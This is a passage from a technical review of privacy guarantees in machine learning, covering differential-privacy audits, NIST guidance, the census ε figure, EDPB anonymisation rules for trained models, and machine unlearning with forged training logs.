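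More recent methods get tighter bounds from a single run. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports tight results for several common private algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses. Each score is a sum of many noisy contributions from the training steps, so the scores approximately follow one bell curve for canaries that were in the data and another for those that were not. The method estimates the position and width of both curves and calculates ε from their overlap. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, it gave a lower bound of about 6.7, whereas two earlier one-run methods gave 4.7 and 3.3. The improvement depends on the bell curves being accurate, and the auditor has to see the noisy gradient at every step, which a customer who downloads the finished weights cannot do.

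### Looking for the mistake in the code

A successful audit shows that something is wrong, but not where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) built a test that also locates the error. The test relies on the principle that a private program should use the data directly only in a few steps that add noise. The rest of the program should depend on the data only through the outputs of those steps.

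The tester runs the program on one dataset and records the output of each noisy step, then runs it again on a neighbouring dataset but makes each noisy step return its recorded output. If anything outside those steps changes between the two runs, data has leaked without passing through a noisy step. The tester also measures how much the inputs to each noisy step differ between the runs. If they differ by more than the sensitivity the programmer declared, the noise is too small, which is the kind of mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found.

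Cebere and colleagues applied this test to 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that affected the stated guarantees. The libraries included Opacus, which many researchers use for private training, and SmartNoise, which is used for private statistics. They report that most violations occur when programmers connect the parts and underestimate sensitivity, scale the noise wrongly or add up ε incorrectly. The basic noise-adding steps are seldom at fault. The test takes little enough computation to run whenever a programmer changes the code, but it can find only mistakes that show up on the datasets the tester tries.

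### What a failed attack is worth

Most trained models have no proven ε, and their developers point to failed attacks as evidence of privacy instead. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, November 2026), from the Swedish research institute RISE, argues that a failed attack means little until someone has measured what the attack could have found. The paper responds to draft European guidelines on anonymisation, which call for testing but do not say how good a test has to be.

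In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and the tester applies it to 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the tester should expect one flag. Two or three would also be unremarkable, but chance alone produces four or more only about 2 per cent of the time. A model that exposes two patients in a thousand could easily pass. Brännvall and colleagues use "detection limit", a term from laboratory measurement, for the smallest leak that a test can reliably show.

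They also want to know a test's bias (whether it systematically over- or underestimates the leak) and its uncertainty. A test on typical records, for instance, will underestimate the risk to unusual ones. Trying the test on cases where the answer is known, such as models with canaries planted in their training data, is the way to measure all this. European law already requires makers of medical diagnostic tests to establish a detection limit where one applies, and banks have their risk models validated independently. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments on tests. Its argument also applies to privacy audits, since a weak audit can pass faulty code.

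An exercise run by NIST shows how much the choice of attack matters. In 2025 NIST invited outsiders to attack models that four simulated organisations had trained to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. For each of 73 plants, the attackers had to say which organisation had trained on it, if any. They could query the models, and one organisation was secretly helping them. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the entry that did best overall. The last column gives the accuracy of similar models that he trained afterwards in a separate simulation:

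| Protection | Plants his attack placed correctly | Accuracy of the seed-colour model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 of 73 (53%) | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 28 of 73 (38%) | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 18 of 73 (25%) | 16–47% |

Random answers would place about 26 per cent of the plants correctly, so the attack failed at ε = 10. But the models at ε = 10 had barely learned to predict seed colour, which guessing among four colours would get right 25 per cent of the time. A model that has learned almost nothing has little to leak, so its resistance to the attack is poor evidence that a useful model with the same ε would also resist it.

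The results at ε = 200 depended on the attack. De Carvalho Bertoli had the correct membership labels for one organisation, covering 13 members and 103 non-members. At a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent, a simplified version of the LiRA attack found none of the 13 members, while his own attack, which combines seven weaker ones, found four. A tester who ran only the first attack could have reported that the model was safe. At ε = 10 both attacks found none, but with only 13 members that result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an attack that catches one member in five.

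Even the drop from 39 to 28 plants could be chance, since a difference that large would arise about one time in 15 between two equally exposed models. The unprotected models also differed slightly in design from the others, so noise was not the only thing that changed.

### What NIST asks of a claim

In March 2025 NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which a 2023 executive order on AI had called for. Two of its four authors, Joseph Near and David Darais, had helped invent backpropagation clipping, so they knew from experience that code can be faulty even when the proof is correct.

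The guidelines arrange the parts of a claim as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on those below. At the top are the privacy parameters and the unit of privacy. The middle layers cover whether the algorithm and its code are correct and whether the results are accurate enough to use and free of bias against particular groups. At the bottom are the people and systems that handle the raw data. If a hospital publishes statistics with ε = 1 per patient but any employee can open the underlying database, the stated ε is correct but does not protect patients from the staff. NIST also asks whether the organisation needs to collect the data.

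Throughout, the NIST guidelines mark "privacy hazards", which are common ways for a true statement to mislead. One hazard is a guarantee that covers only a unit smaller than a person, such as a hospital visit or, for a language model, a text sequence, when readers will assume it covers the whole person.

An evaluator who follows the guidelines will know what to ask but not which answers to accept. NIST sets no maximum ε, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set one. They add that NIST discusses audits without explaining how to show that an audit works.

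### Why the census figure was hard to read

The most widely discussed ε comes from the US Census Bureau, which added noise to the 2020 population counts used for drawing electoral districts and announced a total of ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, critics concluded that the guarantee was nearly empty. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated that these values would allow an attacker with a false positive rate of 1 per cent to achieve a true positive rate of 99.9999997 per cent.

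Terada, Ito and colleagues, in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (November 2026), traced where the number came from. The Bureau had measured its total privacy budget in ρ, which Google uses for its keyboard models, at about 2.63. It converted the budgets for people and for housing units to ε separately, giving 17.14 and 2.47, and a press release added the two to get 19.61. For the same noise, converting the total in one step gives 17.44, and the simpler formula used for the keyboard models gives 18.2.

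The conversion also loses information. Noise from a bell curve, which is roughly what the Bureau added, has a different ε for every δ, so any one pair is a single point on a curve. Terada and colleagues went back to ρ and calculated the highest true positive rate it allows at a given false positive rate. They then looked for the ε that would set the same limit if δ were 0:

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate under the published pair | Highest true positive rate under ρ | Equivalent ε |
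|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9999% | 69.8% | 4.25 |
| 5% | over 99.9999% | 94.7% | 2.94 |
| 10% | over 99.9999% | 96.2% | 3.18 |

These are worst-case limits for an attacker who may know everyone else's record. If the noise is treated as an exact bell curve, the limit at 1 per cent falls to 48.7 per cent, which corresponds to ε = 3.89.

The reinterpretation shows that 19.61 overstated how weak the guarantee is, but 4.25 can't replace it, because each equivalent ε holds at only one false positive rate. The equivalent ε is lowest at a rate of about 5 per cent and grows as the rate falls below that. Under the bell-curve approximation, it is about 5.4 at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the rate that Carlini and colleagues consider more informative about exposed individuals. Terada and colleagues suggest reporting a range, which runs from 2.93 to 4.25 for rates between 1 and 10 per cent. The choice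 of interval then affects the reported figures, much as the choice of δ did.

None of these figures covers everything the Bureau released. It published state population totals and the number of housing units in each block without noise, and the figures exclude later tables from the same census, which add to the total privacy loss.

Another way to explain ε is as a change in somebody's belief. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example from earlier work in which employees say whether they feel supported by their manager, who sees only a noisy count. The guarantee is ε = 0.1 with δ = 10⁻⁷. If the manager thought an employee was equally likely to have answered "no" or "yes", then with a probability of at least 99 per cent, he will put the chance of a "no" between 48 and 52 per cent after seeing the count.

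Kazan and colleagues prove something weaker than the claim that this range holds with probability 1 − δ, which rests on a common mistake about what δ means. When δ is 0, they also give the largest possible change in an attacker's belief, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. For ε = 1 it is 24.5 percentage points, as when a suspicion of about 38 per cent rises to 62, and an employee can understand that number without knowing the mathematics behind it.

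Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, propose a privacy label modelled on food labels. The 12 specialists they interviewed agreed that every deployment should publish ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but often disagreed about which values are normal. Missing or unclear details can mislead even experts. In one data release, the publishers stated the unit unclearly, so researchers concluded that the guarantee was weaker than claimed, and the publishers had to explain what they meant. A label would let readers compare guarantees, but it would not show whether the code delivers them.

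### How encryption standards divide the work

Someone who buys encryption software rarely has to choose or interpret a security parameter, because NIST has already done so. Its 2024 standard for ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, allows three sets of parameters, each corresponding to a stated level of difficulty for an attacker. The algorithm's designers supplied a security definition and a reduction from a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

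Separate checks cover the software and hardware. Testers run an implementation on inputs with known correct outputs, and accredited laboratories examine the whole product, called a cryptographic module, including how it stores its keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules that have passed. A module that has passed can still have faults, but an agency can look up whether a laboratory has tested a product and under which version of the rules.

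Researchers can look for faults in protocols, which combine several algorithms, before anyone depends on the design. Engineers published 28 drafts of TLS 1.3 before completing it in 2018, and academic teams analysed the drafts. In 2016, while the engineers could still change the design, Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a proposed way for users to identify themselves late in a connection would have let an attacker impersonate them. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that a computer using a key shared in advance could be tricked into connecting to itself. The earlier proofs did not cover this case because they assumed that each holder of such a key plays only one role. A stated ε likewise applies only to the situation it describes.

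The arrangement was tested in an unusual way on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth described a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly with problem size than the exponential time cryptographers hope these problems require. ML-KEM and NIST's signature standard ML-DSA both use structured lattices.

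A panel of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack breaks neither standard. On 3 December NIST announced that it remained confident in both. The reviewers could work quickly because the standards specify the lattice problem and the sizes they depend on, so specialists could check whether the new algorithm solves that problem at those sizes. The proofs had also been checked in the proof checker Lean, so the reviewers could concentrate on what the theorems apply to. The conclusion is provisional, and the panel expects the attack to improve. It still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a large quantum computer would break the older ones.

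### Which of these parts private training has

Differential privacy has one advantage over ML-KEM in that no new algorithm, quantum or otherwise, can raise a correctly proven ε. If someone announces a much stronger membership attack, the guarantee for a model trained correctly with ε = 2 will still hold.

When the LiRA attack appeared in 2021, no authority could have announced which models without a proven privacy guarantee were still safe, because those models had no stated limit to compare with the attack. Each owner would have had to retest their model using its training data.

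The other parts of the arrangement for encryption are incomplete or missing:

| Part | Encryption | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | Security games | Differential privacy |
| Agreed numbers | Approved parameter sets with stated levels | No agreed ε, δ or unit |
| Approved algorithm | Named in standards | DP-SGD by custom, in many variants |
| Check of the code | Accredited laboratories | Voluntary audits and tests such as Cebere and colleagues' |
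| Estimate of the best attack | Public research on the cost of breaking each parameter set | Lower bounds from audits |

The missing numbers may be the hardest to supply. Cryptographers can make the attacker's chance of success low enough that nobody needs to argue about it, and stronger encryption usually takes only a little more computing time. A smaller ε reduces accuracy, and the right balance between privacy and accuracy differs for a census, a hospital and a keyboard. A standard could still fix the unit of privacy for each kind of use and require developers to state δ and the rule for neighbouring datasets, which would remove much of the confusion around figures like 19.61.

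Testing laboratories can check an encryption module by running it, but they can't tell from a model's finished weights whether the noise was ever added. A laboratory would have to inspect the code, plant canaries and observe the training run. The developer of a model like VaultGemma would therefore have to give auditors access before training starts. Google's keyboard system, with its public log of programs, comes closest to offering this kind of access to everyone.

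## European data protection law: when a trained model counts as anonymous

Most trained models have no stated ε, but European authorities still have to decide whether a particular model exposes the people in its training data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". It does not cover anonymous information.

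Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and gives the weights to a software company. If the weights are personal data, the company needs a legal basis for holding them, and patients have rights against it, such as access and erasure. If the weights are anonymous, the company has none of these duties. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then makes it anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

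### Whether weights can contain personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. The model breaks text into tokens, and training leaves only numbers that describe how the tokens relate to one another. On this view, the GDPR applies to training, to what users type and to the answers they get, but nobody can demand access to the model itself or deletion from it. Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had argued in 2018 that a model could itself be personal data if attackers can recover training records from it.

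The Irish authority put the question to the EDPB in September 2024, and the EDPB answered in December. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that the model is not anonymous if somebody can extract the data by means they are reasonably likely to use. This is a good reply to the argument about tokens. A compressed file also stores text as numbers that nobody can read directly, and the phone numbers that Noor and colleagues extracted from ordinarily fine-tuned models had been stored in the weights too. But the EDPB did not declare every model personal data, and authorities have to judge each one separately.

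A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody extracts their personal data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. These two routes correspond roughly to white-box and black-box attacks. A filter that blocks phone numbers in a chatbot's answers helps only against queries. Some models can't be anonymous because of their purpose, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person.

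The EDPB lists attacks developers could try, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, and adds that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A developer who tested an image classifier in 2020 with Yeom's loss threshold would have learned little about its resistance to the LiRA attack, which appeared the following year. The EDPB also mentions differential privacy as a method authorities should look for, but gives no values for ε or δ.

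The GDPR requires developers to support their privacy claims, whereas in a privacy audit the auditor has to refute them. If the documentation doesn't convince the data protection authority that the developer took effective measures, the authority may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### Three criteria and a loan application

The general guidance on anonymisation at that time dated from 2014. The EDPB adopted a draft replacement, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on 7 July 2026 and opened it for comment until 30 October. In the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. If several people on a street wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one does both, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies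 that person.

Data that meet three criteria are safely anonymous:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values in the data belongs to only one person |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match the data with other data about the same person |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person |

Further analysis may show that data are anonymous even if they fail a criterion. As *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) explains, a record can be unique in a dataset without letting anyone who holds the data find the person it describes.

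A file of weights usually has no rows to isolate or match, so No Inference is the most important criterion for models. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it rests on the data under examination and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the population.

The EDPB illustrates this with a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies the pattern to a new applicant, who was never in the records, and concludes that lending to them is risky. The applicant may be refused the loan, but the conclusion doesn't come from their data, so the records may still meet the criterion. Dwork reasoned the same way about her example of Alice, a smoker whose risk of lung disease is revealed by a study.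 But the bank's conclusion about the applicant is itself personal data, so the GDPR still governs what the bank does with it.

### The comparison with and without one person

With a large model, it is usually impossible to trace how a conclusion arose. For such cases, the EDPB proposes applying the anonymisation procedure A to both the original dataset D and D′, a copy without any data relating to a man called John Smith. The tester then tries to infer something about Smith from A(D) and from A(D′). If the inference works equally well with both, it is based on information about the general population. If it works only with A(D), it relies on Smith's data, and the released data relate to him.

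Suppose one of the bank's past borrowers applies for another loan. A model trained without her record may rate her as risky because of her income and debts, which the criterion allows. But if only the model trained with her record gives her a bad rating, because she once missed a payment, that model has revealed something about her.

D and D′ are neighbouring datasets in the sense of differential privacy. As in differential privacy, the comparison allows conclusions about groups and isolates the effect of one person's participation. Brännvall and colleagues also interpret membership inference as an attempt to tell A(D) from A(D′). Under this interpretation, differential privacy puts an upper limit on the difference that these attacks try to detect.

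However, the EDPB's comparison removes all data relating to John Smith, no matter who wrote them, while VaultGemma's guarantee covers only one sequence. If Ada's phone number appears in a hundred colleagues' emails, the comparison would remove all hundred mentions. The guarantee rules out practically nothing about a number that appears in a hundred sequences. The legal unit is close to the ideal that Brown and colleagues proposed, the secret itself, and is hard to apply for the same reason, because someone must find every relevant passage.

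Training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data differ, but the EDPB describes the comparison as if each dataset led to one fixed result. Hayes and colleagues found that an attack's result for a text could change when they only reordered the data. A tester who trains one model with Smith's data and one without can't tell whether a difference comes from his data or from chance. Differential privacy avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of outputs, which auditors estimate by training many models with his data and many without.

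The EDPB also gives no number. According to a footnote in the draft, data relate to a person if they lead to a "significantly different 'posterior belief'" on which somebody could act. Differential privacy limits this change in belief. At ε = 1, an insurer's suspicion about a customer could rise from 50 to 73 per cent, which might lead it to refuse the customer, or from 1 to 2.7 per cent, which probably would not. The same ε might therefore pass or fail, depending on the starting suspicion and the decision at stake. The draft does not mention differential privacy, so a developer with a proven ε cannot know whether it is small enough.

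The comparison can also miss what relatives' data reveal about Ada. Suppose her nine relatives take part in the survey about a genetic disease and she does not. If the published count convinces a neighbour that she is ill, the comparison shows no reliance on her data, because she contributed no record. Yet nine relatives are hardly "the population at large", which the EDPB defines as a large group described by extrapolating from a sample. A lawyer could also argue that the relatives' genetic data relate to Ada, in which case D′ would have to omit their records too.

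*Anonymization*, a review of the field, traces some of these difficulties to different approaches. Researchers in differential privacy mostly treat privacy as a property of the mechanism, while in law anonymity is a property of the data, often judged in their context. The EDPB's comparison combines the two approaches because it judges one release using evidence from running the procedure on two datasets. This is better than inspecting the release alone, since the same weights can be harmless or revealing depending on the algorithm that produced them. However, the comparison becomes impossible once the developer has deleted the original data. The developer may then argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge, a presumption that others can rebut.

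### Which attackers count

The EDPB allows two ways of applying the criteria, which amount to two threat models. In the contextual approach, the assessor lists everyone who might get hold of the data and asks what means each of them is reasonably likely to use. In the simplified approach, the assessor ignores the differences between these people and asks whether re-identification is possible for anyone with access to the data and any other information that might help. The contextual approach can wrongly classify personal data as anonymous if the assessor overlooks an attacker. The simplified approach can wrongly treat anonymous data as personal, but it is safer in cases of doubt.

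The draft's list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB warns assessors against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, because motives are hard to establish and can change. A legal ban on re-identification can count as an obstacle if people are likely to obey it, but a contract can only supplement technical protection. Anonymity in this sense, like the security of a short encryption key, depends on the attacker having limited resources. The law excludes means that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, but it sets no numerical threshold.

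In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' data. Anyone who knows a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and knows that the patient is in the table, can learn more about them. The institute considers staff with access, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone they might pass the table to. It concludes that none of them would know who is in the table, and that patients' friends and relatives are extremely unlikely to see a leaked copy. The protection therefore depends on keeping secret who is in the table. Differential privacy's guarantee, by contrast, would hold even against a neighbour who knew every other record.

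The idea that data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another comes from the EU's Court of Justice. Its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The Board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The Court held that coded data need not be personal for a recipient who cannot undo the coding and has no other realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments. The Board could identify them, however, so it had to tell them in advance that Deloitte would receive their comments.

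By the same reasoning, a model's weights could be personal data for the developer, who holds the training data, and anonymous for a customer. But under the EDPB's approach, the weights are personal data for the customer too if the customer is likely to pass them on to somebody who can identify people. The EDPB also judges data held by a company that processes it on another's behalf from the other company's perspective. A commentary in Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* criticizes this rule as hard to follow, because the GDPR would not apply to a dataset held by an independent company but would fully apply to the same dataset held by a contractor. The choice of approach matters less for weights published on the internet, because anyone can download them.

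Authorities have already applied the ruling. On 23 September 2026 the Italian authority fined IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over a database covering about a million patients. The company had removed names and addresses but kept one code per patient across visits. Mondaq's *Pseudonymised, Not Anonymous* reports that the authority relied heavily on the draft guidelines, which were still open for comment. IQVIA argued that the data were anonymous to it as a recipient. The authority replied that IQVIA had controlled all the processing from the start and could single out patients by reasonable means. The French authority had fined IQVIA's French company €5 million in May after rejecting a similar argument.

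The European Commission relied on the same ruling to reach the opposite result. In July 2026 it ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with competing search engines. According to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*, the Commission considers the searchers anonymous from the recipients' perspective. The recipients may not re-identify anyone or link the data with other datasets, and independent auditors check that they comply. National authorities could still disagree with the Commission. A pending EU proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would narrow the definition of personal data.

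### Every individual

Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it faces an insignificant risk of re-identification, and one successful attack on one person shows that it is not anonymous. This is a worst-case rule, as in differential privacy. The lottery that publishes one record out of a million would fail it, although the average risk is tiny.

The EDPB adds a condition about the attacker's confidence. In its example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation, but only one result is accurate. The criterion is still met because the attacker cannot tell which one. Carlini and colleagues objected to average scores on similar grounds, since an attacker exposes people only by being confident about particular individuals.

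Testing cannot easily show that a particular person is safe. Brännvall and colleagues point out that attack tests get their statistical power from many records and reveal little about any single one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack would recognise one particular patient less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester would have to train about 300 models on data that include the patient, and the attack would have to fail on all of them. Even then, the result would cover only one attack, and it would describe the learning algorithm more than the one model the hospital releases.

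### Singling out and k-anonymity

The GDPR's preamble names "singling out" as one way of identifying a person but does not define it. Cohen and Nissim tried to define it exactly in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019). In their model, an attacker sees something an organisation has released about a dataset and then gives a description. The attacker isolates a person if exactly one record in the original dataset fits the description.

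Isolation cannot be ruled out entirely, because an attacker can achieve it by luck. In a dataset of 365 random Americans, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37 per cent of the time, even if the organisation releases nothing. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success with a baseline that depends on how rare the description is. Isolating somebody 10 per cent of the time would be unremarkable for a birthday but alarming for "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist". A release is secure if no attacker can use it to isolate people much more often than the baseline for descriptions of that rarity. Like the cryptographic games, this definition measures the attacker's advantage over blind guessing.

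"Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out" proves that differential privacy protects against singling out, which means finding a description that fits exactly one record in the data but almost nobody in the population. Such a description overfits the data, and differential privacy limits overfitting. The paper also proves that k-anonymity does not protect against singling out.

Suppose a k-anonymous table shows 12 patients with identical blurred details, including sex, age range, district, diagnosis and several treatments. Software for k-anonymity keeps the details as precise as it can, so the combination may fit almost nobody outside the table. To single out one patient, an attacker adds "born in March" to the group's description. If birthdays are spread evenly, the chance that exactly one of the 12 was born in March is (11/12)¹¹, or 38 per cent. The baseline chance, for an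 equally rare description chosen without seeing the table, is close to zero.

This finding contradicted the official guidance of 2014, which concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not" pose one. Under the new draft, a k-anonymous table meets the No Record Isolation criterion if the publisher treats every column as an identifying detail, because no record in the table is then unique. Assessors can generally check this criterion by looking at the released data alone, but Cohen and Nissim's attacker isolates a person in the original data.

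This does not mean that every k-anonymous table is personal data. The attacker in this example doesn't learn whether the guess succeeded, so the EDPB might dismiss the attack for the same reason as in the salary example. Cohen and Nissim also present their definition as only part of what the law requires of any technique for making personal data anonymous, so meeting it would not be enough to make data anonymous.

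Their definition has its own weakness, because it does not hold under composition. Publishing one exact count is secure, but a modest number of exact counts from the same dataset can together isolate a person almost every time. In an everyday example from the EDPB, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone who reads both can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A publisher using differential privacy can add up the ε of successive releases and limit the total in advance, but the draft offers no comparable way to track the combined effect of releases.

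### Weights or answers

The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. On the last day the Swedish research institute RISE sent a reply, which Brännvall and colleagues expanded into a paper with seven open questions. One is whether the comparison with and without a person's records should apply to a model's weights or to its answers. A company could ship the weights to customers, or keep them and offer a service that limits the number of queries and returns only labels. A model might pass a test of its answers but fail a test of its weights. The company can withdraw the service if a stronger attack appears, but it can't recall weights that others have copied.

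They also ask under what conditions a differential privacy guarantee could satisfy No Inference in the simplified approach. Such a guarantee seems to suit that approach because it holds for any recipient. Another question is whether simple models need attack tests. If a hospital fits a model with a handful of coefficients to several thousand patients, and the model performs almost equally well on those patients and on new ones, the hospital might reasonably argue that the tests are unnecessary. Findata, the Finnish authority that controls research access to health data, already uses a questionnaire about how the model was built, and attack testing is only one item in it.

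The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation may still change. Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities assessing a model have to consider the most recent EDPB guidelines on anonymisation, so a final version of the comparison would apply to trained models as well as to tables.

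## Data deletion and hidden backdoors: what inspecting a trained model cannot show

Researchers first tried to define two goals as properties of a model's trained weights: that the model no longer reflects a deleted record, and that it contains no secret trigger planted by whoever trained it. They found that nobody could establish either property by examining the weights, so they redefined both goals in terms of the procedure that produced them.

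### Deletion as a comparison with retraining

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have an organisation erase their personal data, and California has a similar law. If a patient asks a hospital to erase her data, it can delete her row from its database, but a model already trained on that row may still contain what it learned from it. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) formalised this problem in *Making AI Forget You*. They observed that for many kinds of model the only complete remedy is to retrain from scratch without the record, and they found much faster methods for one simple task, sorting data into clusters.

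Retraining has been the yardstick ever since. Let A be the learning algorithm, D the training data, D_f the records to delete and D_r the records that remain. A deletion procedure U starts from the trained model A(D) and may also consult both sets of records. In the notation of *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025), U performs exact unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

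Pr[U(A(D), D_r, D_f) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S].

The model after deletion must have the same distribution as if nobody had ever trained on the deleted records.

Retraining meets this definition trivially. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which Papernot co-wrote, describes a way to meet it with less computation. The developer divides the training data into, say, ten separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the ten answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on that record, but each model learns from only a tenth of the data.

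Approximate unlearning allows the two probabilities to differ by the factor e^ε and the slack δ familiar from differential privacy:

Pr[U(A(D), D_r, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. If A is itself differentially private, a procedure that does nothing meets this definition. Google could answer a request to delete one sequence from VaultGemma's training data by leaving the model alone and stating ε = 2. But *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that differential privacy is sufficient and not necessary. A deletion procedure can look up the record it has to remove, whereas a private algorithm has to hide every record in advance and loses accuracy by doing so.

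*Forget Unlearning* (2022) found a gap in such definitions when people decide what to delete after seeing an earlier model. Suppose ten of Alice's relatives agree to withdraw their records if the hospital's model reveals that she has a certain disease. It does, so they withdraw. Alice then withdraws too, and the hospital retrains from scratch on the remaining records. This is exact unlearning, yet anyone who knows about the agreement and notices that the relatives are missing can work out Alice's diagnosis. To prevent this, the hospital must also protect the records it still holds, so that its earlier models reveal little that could influence deletion requests.

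### Leaving no trace

A record can leave traces outside the model as well as in it. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion for everything an organisation does with a person's data. Like semantic security, the definition compares two situations. In the real world, a user gives the organisation some data and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, she never contacts the organisation. The organisation complies if the contents of its memory after the deletion, together with its communication with everyone else, have almost the same distribution in both worlds.

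This definition covers traces that ordinary erasure leaves behind. If a server stores files side by side and blanks one out, the gap still shows how long the file was. A model that still depends on the data is a trace too. An organisation that has sold the data also fails, because it can't take them back, although Garg and colleagues describe a variant for organisations that pass on deletion requests to their partners. Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring less: an organisation must erase the data, but not what it derived from them. The EDPB later took the view that model weights can themselves contain personal data, which narrows the difference between the definition and the GDPR.

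Users can also create traces that no organisation could track. Suppose a service uses a secret key to turn each real name into a pseudonym, and a user opens a second account under his own pseudonym. If he deletes only the first account, the service can still recover his real name by applying its key to the name on the second. The definition avoids such cases by assuming that the user asks the service to delete everything he sent and passes nothing on to others.

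Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this definition combines deletion with privacy by requiring that no outsider can tell whether the data were ever there. A public message board could never meet that requirement, because readers see each post before its author deletes it. Their alternative drops the privacy requirement and can be met with data structures that hide the order of past operations, so more kinds of organisation can show that they comply.

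Both definitions are for an honest organisation that wants to know whether its own procedures work. Garg and colleagues note that an organisation cannot, in general, prove to a user that it has deleted their data, since a dishonest one can always keep a secret copy.

### The same weights with and without a record

Inspecting a model's weights may not show whether a training record has been deleted. Some deletion methods adjust the weights directly, and their inventors consider them successful if the result is close to a model retrained without the record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia et al., 2021) showed that a model can pass this test without any deletion, because training with the record and training without it can produce almost identical weights.

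Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and two large batches from the same population have nearly the same average. If b is the batch size and σ² is the total variance of the update from a single record, the probability that a batch's update lies farther than r from the population average is at most σ²/(b·r²), so doubling the batch size halves the bound.

Suppose the hospital has to delete Alice's record but wants to keep its model. It has a log of the weights and the batch at every training step. Wherever a batch contains her record, the hospital looks for a batch without it that produces almost the same update, and logs that one instead. The edited log is a plausible history of training that never used Alice's record and ends in the weights the hospital already has. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle made of borrowed bricks. If two friends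 lent identical bricks, you can't tell from the castle whose were used.

They tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. To remove one image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step were about 10⁻⁶ from the logged weights. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

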